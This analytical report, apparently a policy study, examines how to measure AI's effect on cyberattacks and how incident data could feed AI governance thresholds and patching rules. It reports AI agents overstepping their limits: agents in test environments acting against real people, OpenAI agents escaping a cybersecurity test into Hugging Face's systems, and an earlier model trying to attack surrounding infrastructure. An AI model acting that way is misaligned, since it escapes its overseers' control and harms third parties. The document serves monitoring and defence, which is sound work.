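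Monthly counts of published flaws show the same trade-off in real data. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), organisations published an average of 3,983 CVEs a month in 2025. The monthly counts had a standard deviation of 587, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is 5,744. The count first crossed this limit in March 2026, at 5,923. It fell just below the limit in April but has stayed above it since, reaching 17,223 in November. Epoch AI notes that early users of Mythos Preview had found bugs with it before it was announced in April, which may have contributed to the March figure.

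The same rule based on the 2023 counts would have raised an alarm in March 2024, when 3,288 CVEs exceeded a limit of 2,952. But in February the maintainers of Linux had gained the right to issue CVE identifiers, and they went on to assign thousands for bug fixes in older versions. The chart would have correctly detected a change in the counts, but AI didn't cause that change.

These counts cover published flaws, not attacks. They show that monthly data can reveal a change within weeks, but CrowdStrike has not yet published its yearly average for the same months.

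### The case for relying on incidents

Incident data record what attackers actually did, which no test can do. A model may perform well in a simulation but be of little use to criminals. AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for the November test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run.

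A jump in capability also may not lead to a jump in attacks. Epoch AI cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 launched without catastrophe despite matching Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Even so, a government that treated every jump in test scores as an emergency would sometimes act too soon.

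Tests of the newest models can miss how attackers use older ones. In almost all the cases in CrowdStrike's October report, the groups used older versions, and two of them had little skill. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Testers might have predicted that such an attack was possible, but only an investigation could establish that it had happened.

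Capability data have gaps as well. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around 1 October. Simulations can also become too easy within months. AISI spent five months building the one that GPT-6.2 Astra solved, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

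These are good reasons to investigate incidents and publish the results quickly, but they don't support relying on the yearly figures for dwell time, breakout time and time to exploit, which don't show whether an attacker used AI. Investigators can find that in AI agents' own records and publish it much sooner. On 21 October, for example, CrowdStrike described campaigns that ran from May to August.

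Counts of intrusions run by AI agents can also show that their use is growing while it is still limited. Suppose agents carried out 1% of criminal intrusions in the first half of 2026 and their share tripled every six months, in line with the growth that CrowdStrike reported for the second half. Their share would be 3% in late 2026, 9% in early 2027 and 27% in late 2027. Even if agents broke out instantly, the average breakout time would be only 2% below its trend for 2026 and 18% below for 2027, and neither drop would stand out in such a short yearly series. The 2027 average would not appear until February 2028, when agents would already be carrying out more than a quarter of intrusions. A count of agent-run intrusions would show the growth by the end of 2026.

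## Measures that could isolate AI's effect

A count of intrusions run by AI agents shows how often attackers use AI, but not how much faster or more successful AI makes them. Measuring that requires comparisons in which little besides the AI changes. Yearly averages can't isolate AI's effect because attackers, victims and defenders also change from year to year. Each measure below holds at least one of these constant or records more directly what the AI did.

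### Commands per hour

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says AI agents issue 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while people issue dozens an hour. He compared agents in some intrusions with people in others, so the victims and tasks may also have differed.

*AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports a closer comparison from Unit 42. In some of the attacks Unit 42 investigated, the median gap between commands fell 17-fold, from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds, once an agent took over from a person. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate AI's effect, because an attacker may hand the routine work to the agent and keep the steps that need thought.

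A high command rate doesn't mean the intruder is making progress. Lahousse also reports that Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins in one campaign, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. An ordinary password-guessing script could do the same. Good defences can also raise the count. The Dutch company Eye Security found that when a web server simply refuses a request, an agent tends to keep trying.

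Command rates are therefore more useful for recognising agents than for measuring the danger they pose. Attackers could disguise an agent by adding pauses, but this would slow it down.

### Decoys that stay the same

A honeypot can present the same machine to every attacker for years. If it does, a fall in attack times can't be due to weaker victims or slower defenders.

Amazon has enough decoys to produce such a series. In 2023 its MadPot network recorded more than 100 million possible threats a day, about 500,000 of which went far enough for Amazon to class them as malicious, according to AWSInsider (2023). The only timed attack by an agent made public from 2026 is the one that lasted 12 minutes 42 seconds. According to Columbus, it took place in July and consisted of 94 events without a syntax error, and the agent could respond in less than half a second. If each event was a command, the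 agent issued about 440 an hour, less than a third of CrowdStrike's figure. Working out what AI added would require a time for a skilled person or an ordinary script on the same decoy.

A useful series would need hundreds of attacks. If attack times follow the exponential pattern used earlier, the number of completed attacks needed in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in the average is

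2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.223)² ≈ 315

Here 0.223 is the fall on a logarithmic scale, and 2.8 combines the 80% chance with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

The decoy's owner also has to tell AI agents from scripts, and speed alone isn't enough because simple scripts respond quickly too. But a simple script carries on regardless of the decoy's answer, and a person adapts slowly, so a visitor that adapts within a second is probably an agent. To test for this, the decoy could vary its answers at random and record what each visitor does next.

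Eye Security tried something similar during a real attack. A researcher found a Chinese phrase in the code of ARTEX, the open-source agent system, that makes the agent give up on a target. Eye Security set a client's firewall to answer ARTEX's requests with the phrase, and the attack traffic fell. Defenders could estimate how many of a decoy's visitors were running unmodified copies of ARTEX by sending the phrase to a random half of them, but only until attackers removed it from the code.

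Decoys mostly attract attackers who search the whole internet for easy targets. A spy targeting one ministry won't visit them, and skilled intruders may recognise a decoy and leave.

### Internet telescopes

An internet telescope records traffic sent to addresses that offer no real service. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, used one called DScope to measure when attackers first exploited new flaws. DScope ran about 300 rented Amazon servers at a time. Each ran for about ten minutes before a new one at another random address replaced it. The servers accepted every connection but never replied to the data they received.

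Between March 2021 and March 2023, the network telescope DScope collected 3 terabytes of traffic at 5 million addresses. The researchers searched it for known attack patterns and reconstructed when attackers had exploited 63 flaws. In half the cases, DScope recorded the exploitation more than 30 days before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue. A telescope can therefore supply much better end dates for time to exploit than a catalogue.

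Pauley and colleagues also found that the result depends on whether one counts flaws or attacks. Under an earlier model, which checks whether events such as the fix and the first attack happened in the right order, disclosure worked only 56% of the time. But existing intrusion-detection rules could have stopped 95% of the exploit traffic. A few early attacks can make a flaw's disclosure look like a failure even if most attacks come after defenders are ready.

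DScope would miss most targeted attacks. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so an attacker who sent an exploit to 200 of them at random would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching one of DScope's 300 active servers. DScope also doesn't reply to visitors, so it records only their first message, which gives little indication of whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent it.

Researchers can also search the internet for attackers' servers. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by counting internet addresses, and that 90% of them first appeared after the software was removed from GitHub. The nonprofit Shadowserver found about 4,200 reachable installations of 15 such systems on 23 November, and ARTEX usually makes up about 70% of its count. The figure of 8,427 is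 probably a total of addresses seen over a longer period, during which one panel may have used several.

These counts can rise before attacks do, because attackers have to install the software first. But legitimate security testers also use ARTEX, and careful attackers hide their panels.

### AI developers' own records

A developer such as Anthropic can see an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. It could use its logs to measure how long a user took to get from the first question about a target to the first stolen password, and to identify which steps the model carried out alone. In their study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues instead counted 13,873 uses of attack techniques. They found that between the first and second half of the year, tool development fell 12%, searching for accounts on a victim's systems rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%. These changes suggest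 attackers were starting to use Claude more inside victims' networks.

The share of steps that a model carries out without human help would be a better measure of what AI adds to an attack than the number of techniques used. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 received the maximum risk score, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in having software that let Claude link the steps together and choose the next one.

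A developer could correct for improvements in detection by running its current detection system on the logs it kept from earlier years. It would still often not know whether an attack succeeded, and nobody keeps such logs for attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Trials with and without AI

The missing baseline is what the same people would achieve without AI. Researchers can observe it by giving AI to a random half of a group. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission). They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, in which only an outer zone was reachable from the internet. The AI group used the coding agent Claude Code, running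 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other group could not use any language model.

The researchers checked each reported weakness against the evidence and scored it from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a target.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
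| Participants with findings in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who tested targets outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The participant with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI raised the share of participants who got into the internal network by 50 percentage points. The groups were small, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 points.

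Yu and colleagues also let the same AI system attack the network alone. It scored 76, higher than the average for participants with AI, but never got into the internal network. Someone who judged the system by its score would have overestimated how far into the network it could get.

These results come from one network and depend heavily on its particular weaknesses. Of the 13 people who got inside with AI, 12 entered through the same web application, so the AI group might have done much worse if that application had been secure. Two participants without AI got in through a gateway that nobody in the AI group exploited. The group without AI may also have been out of practice at working without it, since 95% of 167 people with testing experience surveyed for the same study had used AI tools for this work in the past year. On the other hand, a stronger model would probably have helped the AI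 group more.

The trial measured what people achieved in eight hours. A similar trial could also measure speed by recording when each participant first got inside. Comparing times only among those who succeeded would be misleading, because the three who succeeded without AI were probably among the best in their group, while the 13 who succeeded with it were a more ordinary mix.

It is less clear who benefits most. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which people with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise scored competitively, while people with moderate hacking expertise who were new to AI solved few challenges. But those who are good with AI may also be better at programming or quicker to learn. A trial could test whether beginners or professionals benefit more by recruiting both and giving AI to a random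 half of each group.

### The Dutch institute's clocks

Defenders can time each stage of their own response, as the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure did in September 2026 after attackers got in through two zero-days in its ticketing software, Zammad.

| Stage | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 minutes | 1% |
| First response | 19 hours | 67% |
| Containment | 9 hours | 32% |

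The total is 28 hours 19 minutes. Instant detection would have saved only 19 minutes, while halving the wait for a first response would have saved nine and a half hours. The US agency CISA has since urged organisations to contain such intrusions faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

*Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that the attackers went from running code as an ordinary user to full control of the machine "in seconds, due to the agentic part of this hack". A prepared script could have been as fast. The notes the agent left in the attackers' scripts to justify its actions are better evidence of AI, because a human attacker would be unlikely to bother writing them.

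Even a much slower attacker could have finished within 28 hours, so the agent's speed may not have changed the outcome. The institute limited the damage partly by dividing its network into segments, which works against attackers of any speed.

Stage times depend on an accurate starting point. Columbus dates the attack to 21 September, but Muncaster writes that the institute noticed suspicious activity on 24 September. Together, those dates would make the detection time about three days instead of 19 minutes. However, 24 September was probably the day of the announcement, since DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response site, lists its first blog post about the breach under that date.

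Most organisations do not share these timings. They could make their timings comparable from year to year by having a red team repeat the same attack at the same pace each year, so that any change would come from the defenders.

### Counting cases that have not finished

Some of the existing series are worth correcting. The simplest correction is to use a fixed follow-up period, such as VulnCheck's 31 days, which removes most of the right truncation but covers only what happens within that period.

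A survival curve shows the share of cases still open after each day. It uses more of the data because it includes cases that hadn't ended when last checked. Cyentia demonstrates the method on 1,000 vulnerabilities in companies' systems, 250 of which were still open at the last check. The other 750 took an average of 70 days to fix. Treating the open ones as fixed on the day of the last check raises the average to 108 days, which is still too low.

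The standard method, called Kaplan–Meier, multiplies the chances of staying open from one day to the next. Owners fixed 10 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities on day 0 and 27 of the remaining 990 on day 1, so the share still open was

(1 − 10/1,000) × (1 − 27/990) ≈ 96.3%

Another 23 vulnerabilities were open on day 1 but had no later check. The calculation includes them through day 1 and then drops them, so day 2 starts with 940 vulnerabilities. After three months, about 36% were still open. The method gives no average here because the vulnerability tracked longest is still open.

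CrowdStrike could apply the same treatment to intruders ejected before they spread. Suppose three intruders break out after 10, 20 and 60 minutes, and defenders eject two others after 15 and 30 minutes.

| Time | Intruders still on the first machine | Event | Share not yet broken out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 5 | Breakout | 80% |
| 15 min | 4 | Ejection | 80% |
| 20 min | 3 | Breakout | 53% |
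| 30 min | 2 | Ejection | 53% |
| 60 min | 1 | Breakout | 0% |

The median of the three observed breakouts is 20 minutes. The survival curve first drops below 50% at 60 minutes, and this figure is a better estimate of how long attackers take when defenders don't stop them. The estimate assumes that the ejected intruders would otherwise have been as fast as the rest. If faster intruders set off more alarms, the estimate is too high.

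For time to exploit, the curve should start with all published flaws. Attackers never exploit most of them, so the curve won't fall to 50% and there is no median time to exploit. Analysts can instead report the share exploited within 31, 90 and 365 days.

Dwell time is harder to correct because a survival curve can include unfinished cases only if someone knows they have begun, and here the unfinished cases are intrusions that nobody has discovered. Mandiant could group intrusions by the month they began and publish how many were discovered within a year, but it still could not say how many remain hidden.

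### Splitting the averages and publishing the totals

Reporting results separately for extortionists, spies and insiders would keep a change in the mix of cases from being mistaken for a change in attackers' behaviour. The mix may soon change again. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that attacks by AI agents are increasing demand for incident response. If investigators have to turn clients away, they may take on mainly the most serious cases.

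A further split, between intrusions with and without agents, would help to isolate AI's effect, but the groups that adopt agents may have been faster to begin with. A company that follows the same groups over time can allow for this. Suppose that groups that start using agents cut their average breakout time from 60 minutes to 30, while those that don't cut theirs from 60 to 50. The estimated effect of the agents is then

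(60 − 30) − (60 − 50) = 20 minutes

The estimate is right only if both sets of groups would otherwise have improved equally.

Publishers also need to give totals that include the intrusions defenders stopped, because organisations are much more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt. In November, the Swiss cybersecurity agency said that every agent-driven attack it knew of had led to a break-in, according to Lahousse. In the same week, the security company SOCRadar published an analysis of a server used by a French-speaking criminal known as BabidiGhost. His agent attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a data analysis program, and took over 1,093 of them, a success rate of 5.5%. Differences in targets and tools may also explain some of the gap between the two reports.

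The totals also measure scale. By the criminal's own accounts, he spent about $27 on the model, or 2.5 cents for each installation he took over.

### A small monitoring set

Three measures, published regularly, would cover speed, scale and skill.

| Form of uplift | Measure | Published | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from first access to data theft on unchanged decoys, for agents, scripts and people separately | Monthly | Amazon and other owners of decoys |
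| Scale | Intrusions run by agents, with all attempts and successes, and a fixed definition of an agent | Monthly | CrowdStrike, Mandiant, Unit 42 |
| Skill | Share of beginners and professionals who get into an internal network within eight hours, with and without AI | Every six months | Universities and government testers |

It makes sense to keep the forms of uplift separate, because one can grow without the others. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the agent systems exploit known weaknesses and offer no new capabilities, but let attackers work faster and more persistently at low cost. That fits with the results of Yu and colleagues, since a tool with no new capabilities can still let a particular person into a network they couldn't have entered alone.

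Each trial would need several networks, some of them new, because AI models may learn the solutions to old ones. Developers' records and counts of exposed agent servers would help check the count of agent-run intrusions. If both showed an increase while that count stayed flat, investigators might be failing to recognise agents.

Even together, these measures would miss a spy who slows an agent to a human pace, runs an open-weight model on a private server and attacks only a few victims. They would also miss zero-days that attackers find with AI and save for later. Decoys and test networks have no employees to deceive by phone, so they would not show how much AI helps with voice phishing. Public bodies could run the trials and a telescope, but they would depend for most of the other measures on companies, which can stop publishing their figures at any time.

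## Use in AI governance thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or law requires extra safeguards. The main developers' cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. Developers judge this mostly by testing the model, and consider real attacks only as background. In principle, a threshold could instead use an incident figure, for example by requiring tighter controls on new models once average breakout time drops below ten minutes.

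### What triggers safeguards today

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful to attackers. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

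Each new frontier model first goes through automated tests, and preset scores on these tests indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results, can ask for deeper tests by human experts, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. In a footnote, the framework describes experience from past deployments as an important source on existing risks, and cautions that safeguards may also be needed against harms that have never occurred.

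In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and the model found and used two zero-days during that test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. None of this evidence concerned attacks by criminals or spies. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September.

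The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Yet rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes offensive cyber as the biggest driver of change in the company's latest risk assessment. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview in April without a formal cyber threshold. A company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then can't check whether it acted at the level it had promised.

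The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its cyber threshold at a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company uses "early warning" tests to check whether a model is approaching that threshold.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to using incident data. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and the code lists historical incident data among the sources they may consult when analysing a risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the code, has three cyber tiers, and the upper two closely follow High and Critical. OpenAI may use post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents in its risk analysis, but the number of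 incidents does not determine a model's tier.

### Speed thresholds for AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic already use speed as a threshold in another field, the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes what it calls a lagging indicator. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

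Anthropic's version applies only if the company sees or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much to the research. It adds the condition that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Criminals' average breakout time in 2025 would just have qualified as a doubling of the first of these rates. The average had been falling by about 22% a year. Two years of decline at that rate would have cut it from 48 minutes to 29.4, and CrowdStrike reported 29 after one year. But the average fell by about 43% a year from 2018 to 2021, before attackers had capable language models. Doubling that rate would have required a fall to about 15 minutes, so 2025 would not have qualified. Showing that AI caused the change would be harder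 still. Anthropic can see which of its researchers' work a model did, but no one has published average breakout times with and without AI.

### What the reporting laws could add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

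A developer knows which of its models was involved in an incident, so these reports could supply information that the yearly averages lack. But SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The $1 billion threshold is over 300 times the median loss per incident in Cyentia's data. Probably none of the AI-run intrusions that Anthropic, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 have described would qualify on those grounds.

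The state will therefore receive a few reports on extreme cases and learn little about how common AI-assisted attacks are. The public will learn even less, since California's emergency services office has to publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Each report also needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Lawmakers could make the reports more useful by lowering the reporting threshold for cyberattacks and asking which steps the model carried out alone and when each began.

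Company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds. If developers keep basing thresholds on tests, incident reports will reach the state without affecting when safeguards apply.

### A trial rule

Suppose an agency required developers to re-test their models whenever average breakout time fell by more than a third in a year. The next table applies this rule to CrowdStrike's published figures.

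| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before | Re-test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 h 28 min | −50% | Yes |
| 2021 | 1 h 38 min | −63%, or a slight rise | Unclear |
| 2022 | 1 h 24 min | −14% | No |
| 2023 | 1 h 2 min | −26% | No |
| 2024 | 48 min | −23% | No |
| 2025 | 29 min | −40% | Yes |

From 2022 onwards the rule triggers only for 2025, which looks promising. Whether it triggers for 2021 depends on which of CrowdStrike's two conflicting averages for 2020 the agency uses.

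Whichever is right, the rule would have fired at least once for criminals between 2019 and 2021. Their average was more than nine hours in 2018. Three yearly falls of exactly a third would have brought nine hours down to 160 minutes:

540 × (2/3)³ = 160

The 2021 average was 98 minutes, so at least one of the three falls must have been larger than a third. CrowdStrike may have selected its 2018 cases differently, but the published figures triggered the rule before capable language models existed, so the rule can't distinguish AI-driven acceleration from ordinary acceleration.

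The number of alarms also depends on the limit chosen. The exact fall in 2025 was 39.6%, so a limit of 40% would have produced no alarm for that year, and a limit of 25% would have produced another for 2023.

A similar rule for VulnCheck's data would require a re-test when the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication rose by more than a third. That share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025, an increase of 23%, which would not have triggered a re-test. A threshold of a fifth would have triggered one, but the share fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. An agency that took this fall as a sign that the danger had passed would have relaxed its precautions in the same half-year that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed in either period, so a rule based on that count would not have triggered a re-test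 in either.

### What should follow an alarm

An alarm could trigger stricter safeguards automatically, or lead only to new tests. Either way, the agency needs to know which model to look at, hear about the problem in time and have a set response. It also needs a figure that interested parties can't easily influence.

A fall in the average is a poor trigger for automatic safeguards because it doesn't show which model attackers used. The groups in CrowdStrike's October report used both Claude and DeepSeek, and a developer whose model played no part could reasonably object to new restrictions. Even if an agency restricted every developer it could reach, attackers could still download open-weight models. The figures would also arrive after attackers had been using the models for many months.

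The average is easy to influence, even by accident. Suppose the average is 48 minutes one year and 33 minutes the next, based on 1,000 intrusions. The rule isn't triggered, because a fall of a third would bring the average to 32. If the publisher leaves out a single intrusion that took 24 hours, perhaps because its start time looks doubtful, the average drops to 31.6 minutes and the rule is triggered. CrowdStrike has already changed which intruders it counts, and its chief executive has said that next year's report will need another metric. A security company may gain customers if the rule is triggered, while an AI developer would prefer that it wasn't. If the rule had legal force, both would have a reason to argue over individual cases.

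Re-testing is a more reasonable response, since a false alarm would only take up some testers' time. Re-testing would often add little, because OpenAI already tests each frontier model before release. But the framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools can later get more out of the same model. Re-testing older models with newer tools could therefore reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, and the attackers in CrowdStrike's October report mostly used older versions.

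An investigation of a single attack is a better prompt for this than a yearly average, because it identifies the model and the tools. OpenAI responded this way after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used the hardest tasks from that test to check whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. Astra never tried to, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of the new tests when its usual safeguards were off.

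The incident also led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks while it secured its research systems, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company cited both the incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical, and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not need a preset threshold based on incidents to act, but it knew at once whose agents were responsible and which systems to fix, neither of which it could have learned from a fall in breakout time.

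### Checking a risk model

Incident figures could also test the assumptions behind a threshold. The most developed way to do this is the risk model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. They argue that current frameworks measure capability rather than risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces harm. Their six-step model estimates yearly damage in dollars, which a regulator could compare with a limit.

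1. They choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a method. The nine they kept include ransomware against small companies through a flaw in an internet-facing program, and espionage by a leading state agency.
2. They divide each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, such as initial access and lateral movement. An attack succeeds only if every stage does. The model also includes the number of attackers, their attempts per year and the damage per success.
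3. They estimate each of these values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. They pick tests to represent AI's ability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, with the time that the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay researchers for finding them.
5. Experts estimate how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a test task of a given difficulty. For one scenario, nine experts gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at larger scale.
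6. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, and combines them into a distribution of yearly damage.

The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

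None of the model's inputs is a duration, so someone has to convert the incident figures before using them.

| Figure | Value it could help estimate | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | Chance that lateral movement succeeds | How soon defenders eject intruders |
| Time to exploit | Chance of getting in through a flaw | How soon victims patch |
| Dwell time | Damage from a successful espionage operation | What the spies took, and when |
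| Hand-off time | Attempts per year by groups that buy access | How many intrusions each group can handle |

The conversion makes a large difference. Suppose AI cuts the average time an undisturbed intruder needs to break out from 60 minutes to 30. If breakout and ejection times follow the exponential pattern used earlier, the intruder's chance of reaching a second machine is the defenders' average ejection time divided by the sum of the average ejection and breakout times.

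| | Defenders need 1 hour | Defenders need 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breakout at 60 minutes | 50% | 91% |
| Chance of breakout at 30 minutes | 67% | 95% |
| Increase in expected damage | 33% | 5% |

The same gain in attacker speed raises expected damage by a third at a company with quick defenders but by only a twentieth at one with slow defenders, who would have failed to stop the attack anyway. A threshold based directly on breakout time would treat both cases alike.

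Counts of successful attacks could check the model's overall result, provided somebody also knows how many attackers use AI. Imagine 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year and succeed in 5% of them, for 100 successes. Experts expect AI to raise this to 30 attempts and 8%, or 240 successes. Investigators then count 142. One explanation is that every group uses AI and it adds 42% instead of the expected 140%. Another is that the experts were right and only 30% of the groups have adopted AI so far:

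0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 240 = 142

The two explanations have opposite implications for policy. The threshold may be too strict if AI adds less than expected, but most of the harm is still to come if adoption has only begun. Murray and colleagues assume that all attackers in a scenario make full use of AI, so their estimate should exceed the observed harm until adoption is complete. A count of agent-run intrusions would help distinguish the two explanations.

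The baseline is the hardest part to keep up to date. It relies mostly on data from the two or three years before the study, when Murray and colleagues think few attackers used AI. If AI already helped some of those attackers, the model counts that help twice, once in the baseline and once in the experts' estimates. Replacing the old data with figures from 2026 would make this double counting worse. But keeping the old data also causes errors, because attackers get faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Trials with and without AI would be a better source for the difference AI makes.

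Despite these problems, incident figures are more useful in the model than as an alarm. The model concerns AI of a given ability rather than a particular product, so nobody has to link every attack to a developer. Figures that are a year old can still correct an estimate that experts revise once a year. A distorted figure affects only one of many inputs, and critics can see which one. The response to a revised estimate still needs to be agreed in advance. For example, a regulator could require stronger safeguards if the estimate of yearly damage exceeded a published limit.

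### CISA's patching deadlines

Setting patching policy requires much less evidence about AI than setting an AI governance threshold does. If attackers exploit flaws sooner, defenders have to patch sooner, whether or not the attackers used AI.

In May 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that US officials were considering cutting the federal deadline for fixing actively exploited flaws from an average of two or three weeks to three days. CISA (2026) issued the new directive on 10 June. It did not adopt three days for every exploited flaw. The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in CISA's KEV catalogue and on three other conditions:

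- the affected machine is reachable from the internet;
- attackers can automate the attack reliably;
- a successful attack gives total control of the software or access to all its information.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, which reduce to the following table.

| Other conditions met | Flaw in the KEV catalogue | Flaw not in the catalogue |
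|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| One | 14 days | 60 days, or the next major upgrade if the only condition is total control |
| Two | 3 days | 14 days, or 60 if the machine is not exposed |
| Three | 3 days | 3 days |

The directive speeds up work on the riskiest flaws and lets agencies defer action on others. It addresses federal agencies, but AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local partners and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the same measures. The new deadlines also affect private companies that serve the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026.

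AI was part of the reason for the change. In its notice, CISA says AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react", and the Miami Herald quotes CISA official Chris Butera describing the directive as "an initial step" against the abilities of new models. But CISA didn't have to prove that AI had already shortened time to exploit, and if it is wrong about AI, agencies will still have fixed dangerous flaws sooner.

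CISA's rule uses incident data as an automatic trigger. A new listing in the KEV catalogue can cut an agency's deadline from 14 days to three, or from 60 days to 14. This works because each listing, unlike a yearly average, concerns one identifiable flaw, appears soon after the evidence does and leads to a specific action.

Shorter deadlines have drawbacks and limits. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls three days "extremely aggressive" and points out that the deadline assumes a patch or other fix exists. Quick patching also doesn't help victims whose systems attackers entered before the patch came out. Agencies must therefore also check for an existing intrusion in three of the four combinations that give a catalogued flaw a three-day deadline.

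### Whether to include incident data at all

The best argument against using these measures in governance thresholds is that thresholds exist to prevent harm that has not happened yet. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Statistics on ordinary ransomware may stay flat until the year an attack on that scale succeeds, and officials or developers could mistake that stability for evidence of safety.

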